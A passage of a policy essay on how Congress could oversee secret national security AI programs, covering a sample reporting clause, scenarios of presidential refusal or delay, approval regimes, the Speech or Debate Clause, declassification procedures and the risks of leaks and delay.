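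An administration could respond by clearing them slowly. Under *Egan*, it would have a good argument that it alone decides whether a particular person is trustworthy. Congress could at least set a deadline for each decision and require written reasons for a refusal. Neither requirement would force the President to trust anyone.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has experienced investigators, and Forethought wants it to have more capacity to audit national security AI. GAO has a legal right to most agency records and can sue for them. But it can't sue over activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Unless Congress narrowed that exception, hiring more auditors might not give GAO access to an AGI program at the NSA.

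### A sample clause

A short law combining these features could read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. This section covers any AI model that a part of the executive branch builds, adapts or uses in a version not offered to the public, if (A) training it and the models it derives from took more than 10²⁶ operations, whoever did the training, or (B) the government spent more than $20 million on it in a year, counting donated services at their market price.
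2. Within 15 days after this section first covers a model, and every 90 days after that, the agency head shall report to the intelligence, armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. The report shall list every test begun, with all results, and shall include the model's instructions, a summary of its users and uses, and every serious incident. The agency shall keep complete logs and let the committees' cleared staff inspect them.
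3. The agency head may leave out a detail that would identify a human source or expose a current operation, but shall mark each omission and give the reason.
4. The agency head and the program's manager shall each certify, after questioning the staff in writing, that the report is complete apart from the marked omissions.
5. A company that supplies a covered model shall, within 15 days of delivery, tell the same committees the model's name, the delivery date and the agency receiving it. No contract or order may penalize the company for doing so.
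6. If a report is more than 30 days late, no agency may spend money on the model except to secure it or shut it down.

This would also cover some routine systems. A customized model that processes Navy payroll might qualify, and its managers would have to file reports that few people read. Congress could exempt such uses by name, but someone might then label a program that should be reported as payroll to avoid the requirement.

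### Three Presidents

If the clause first covers a model on June 1, 2027, and a company supplied it that day, the agency's report and the company's notice are both due by June 16.

A President might openly refuse to report, claiming that the Constitution lets him keep the program secret and ordering the agency to send nothing. On July 17, when the report is 31 days late, the agency would lose its authority to spend money on the model. Federal employees who willfully spend money Congress has not provided can face criminal charges, and a later President's prosecutors might bring them even if this President's do not. The refusing President's lawyers would reply that Congress cannot use funding to control powers the Constitution gives him. The clause wouldn't settle that dispute, but it would make it public and give a court a specific missed deadline to consider.

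Congress could also respond without going to court. The Senate could refuse to confirm the President's nominees until the report arrived, and Congress could withhold money for his other priorities until then. The House could impeach him, though removing him would take a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

A President can evade a reporting law by delaying, without ever refusing to report. His staff can say that the classification review is unusually complex and should be finished soon, much as Gabbard's office explained its delay over the whistleblower complaint. Under present law, Congress has to keep complaining while the program continues. The spending cutoff would put the pressure on the agency instead. It would work fairly well against pure delay, so a clever administration would submit a report on time, even if it was only two pages long.

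The hardest case is a President who reports selectively. Suppose the program has begun 12 tests by September and its managers do not want to report two of them. The law requires a list of every test begun, so the managers would have to omit both tests from it, and two people would have to sign a false certificate. Staff who inspected the logs might notice computing time that matched no listed test. Falsifying the list is much riskier for the managers than leaving a bad result out of a briefing.

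People in the program would have safer ways to avoid reporting. An engineer could try something informally and not call it a test. Officials could decide not to run a test whose result they would have to report, since the clause doesn't require any tests. They could also label a large part of the program a "current operation" and leave it out. Davidson and colleagues think independent auditors need enough access to verify that the information is accurate and the redactions are appropriate. An auditor could also ask why nobody had tested for something. Auditing would improve on the clause, but the administration would have to let the auditors in.

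### Permission instead of a report

Under O'Keefe's main proposal, Congress would by default forbid the executive branch to use general-purpose AI in certain sensitive areas. These might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. To use a system in one of these areas, the President would have to send Congress a detailed proposal with test results, and Congress would have to pass a law approving it. Officials and vendors who willfully broke the ban could face criminal penalties.

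This approach is attractive because a President who withholds the facts doesn't get his system. Requiring an actual law also avoids the constitutional problem in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), where the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot control executive decisions through a vote of one chamber. In addition, most of O'Keefe's examples involve domestic matters, where the President's claim to exclusive military power is weak.

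But the proposal would allow testing and development before approval, so a secret program could build its model without asking Congress. Congress might also be too gridlocked to approve good systems, a concern O'Keefe accepts as reasonable. Gillibrand's bill, which would require Congress to approve certain autonomous weapons by law, partly addresses this by forcing the measure out of committee after 20 days and limiting Senate debate to 10 hours.

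A more modest idea is to write the President's own rules into law. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, both fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, discuss NSPM-11. Nguyen, a former NSA official, wants Congress to enact the memo's main elements, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks Congress to pay close attention and notes concerns that parts of the administration may not feel bound by Congress's rules.

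Biden's 2024 memorandum required agencies to inventory their high-impact national security AI every year, and Patel suggested that Congress have them publish unclassified summaries. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum before Congress acted on the suggestion. This strengthens Nguyen's argument for a statute, which would have survived the change of President.

However, copying NSPM-11 into law unchanged would do little for oversight, because its reports go to the President's aides. Congress would have to add itself as a recipient. Copying the memorandum would also make permanent the rule that no company may disable a system the government depends on, even one that officials are misusing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's safeguards "lip service".

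Any of these ideas would probably have to pass as part of the annual defense or intelligence bill, and committees have shown some interest. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 3 to approve its fiscal 2027 bill, which would increase oversight of the intelligence agencies' use of AI (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's office announced that some provisions concern the use of AI in decisions that could kill people. The House committee's version would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and give their inspector general new powers (Federal News Network, *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, 2026).

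### What a member may say in public

Suppose a senator reads a report and decides the public should know that the model is searching Americans' messages. She can't formally challenge the classification because Obama's order reserves that process for people an agency has vetted, while members of Congress have access because of their office, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Senator's Challenge to War Powers Secrecy Blocked* explains. But the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause gives her a protection that no agency employee has, since members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber.

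Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska tested the Speech or Debate Clause on the night of June 29, 1971. He called a meeting of the Subcommittee on Buildings and Grounds, which he chaired, and read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. He then put all 47 volumes into the public record and arranged for Beacon Press to publish them. A federal grand jury investigating the leak subpoenaed his aide Leonard Rodberg, and Gravel went to court to stop the questioning.

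In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not question Gravel about the subcommittee meeting, even though the Pentagon Papers had little to do with buildings and grounds. The same protection covered Rodberg when he helped with legislative work that would have been protected if Gravel had done it himself. But the Court held, 5 to 4, that the arrangement with Beacon Press was not legislative work. A grand jury could ask about it, and could ask Rodberg where the papers came from as long as the questions did not concern protected acts. In a 1979 libel case, the Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause does not protect press releases or newsletters either.

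The Speech or Debate Clause would let a senator describe the AGI program on the Senate floor without fear of prosecution for the speech, and newspapers could report what she said. She would take a legal risk by posting the same words online herself. The clause would not protect an engineer who gave her documents about the program.

Her colleagues could still punish her. Each chamber can censure a member, or expel one by a two-thirds vote. In 1975 the House Armed Services Committee cut off Representative Michael Harrington's access to its secret files after he passed on testimony about CIA operations in Chile. An administration might also stop briefing her committee. A member with important information may reasonably decide that she can do more good by keeping her access, which is probably why so few have followed Gravel's example.

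### Letting the chamber decide

Both chambers have procedures for releasing secrets with less risk to any one member, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). The Senate Intelligence Committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest, consults the Senate's two party leaders, and notifies the President, who has five days to object in writing. If he objects, the full Senate considers the matter in closed session and can approve the release, reject it, or send the decision back to the committee. The House Intelligence Committee also votes and gives the President five days to object. If he does, the committee can refer the matter to the full House.

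The Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported after the Snowden leaks that the Senate had not used its procedure for releasing classified information in nearly 40 years. Some members of the Intelligence Committee had said that secrecy kept them from warning the public about the collection of phone records, but they had not tried the one official route open to them. Point of Order (2014) said there should be no serious doubt that the Senate can release secrets over a President's objection, and suggested that the elaborate procedure might explain why the full Senate had apparently never voted to do so. Later that year the committee published the summary of its CIA study, but only after asking the executive branch to declassify it and arguing for months about redactions.

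The House committee used its rule in January 2018, apparently for the first time, to release a Republican memo criticizing FBI surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Trump did not object to that release, but he did when the committee voted to release the Democrats' reply, and the committee published a redacted version about two weeks later. Neither episode shows what would happen if a committee insisted on releasing something a President badly wanted to hide.

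These rules also belong to the intelligence committees, so if the Defense Department told only the armed services committees about an AGI program, the members who knew could not use them. A chamber can instead share a secret with all its members in a closed session. The House held one on surveillance in March 2008, its first in 25 years. A closed House session on an AGI program would inform 435 people, which is too many for most secrets but perhaps not for the question of whether to fund the program.

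### Leaks, theft and lost time

A law that informs more people makes a leak more likely. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* describes how Congress guards against leaks, with security offices in both chambers and rules on who may see a secret and where. A good AGI law would also limit what information leaves the agency. To judge whether a model is dangerous, a committee might need to know that it broke into nine of ten test networks, but not how to repeat the break-ins.

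People who doubt that Congress can keep secrets worry too little about theft. A rival could hack a senator's staff and get secrets that no senator had leaked. In November 2025, the Congressional Budget Office confirmed that an intruder had got into its network. A quarterly report that listed a program's abilities, failures and users in one document would be a valuable target. Officials could keep the report on paper or on computers with no outside connection, and let congressional staff read the logs at the agency. This would make the reports less convenient to use, but that seems acceptable.

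The administration's main objection would probably be that the law would slow it down. In NSPM-11 the White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. In his January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", as Basumallik and colleagues noted. Forethought also takes the risk of delay seriously, because protecting democracy does little good if the democracy then loses to a foreign rival.

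This is a strong objection to requiring approval in advance, which could take months while a rival kept working. It is weaker against the sample clause, which would let the program continue while Congress read the reports. Any competent manager would already have the test results and incident records, so the main burden would be staff time.

Secrecy can also lead to hasty mistakes. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* gives the example of the Gulf of Tonkin. In August 1964 the White House told Congress that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American ships for a second time. That attack almost certainly never happened, and the Navy commander at the scene had already reported doubts about it. Congress authorized the use of force in Vietnam three days after the supposed attack, and most members voted without knowing about the commander's doubts.
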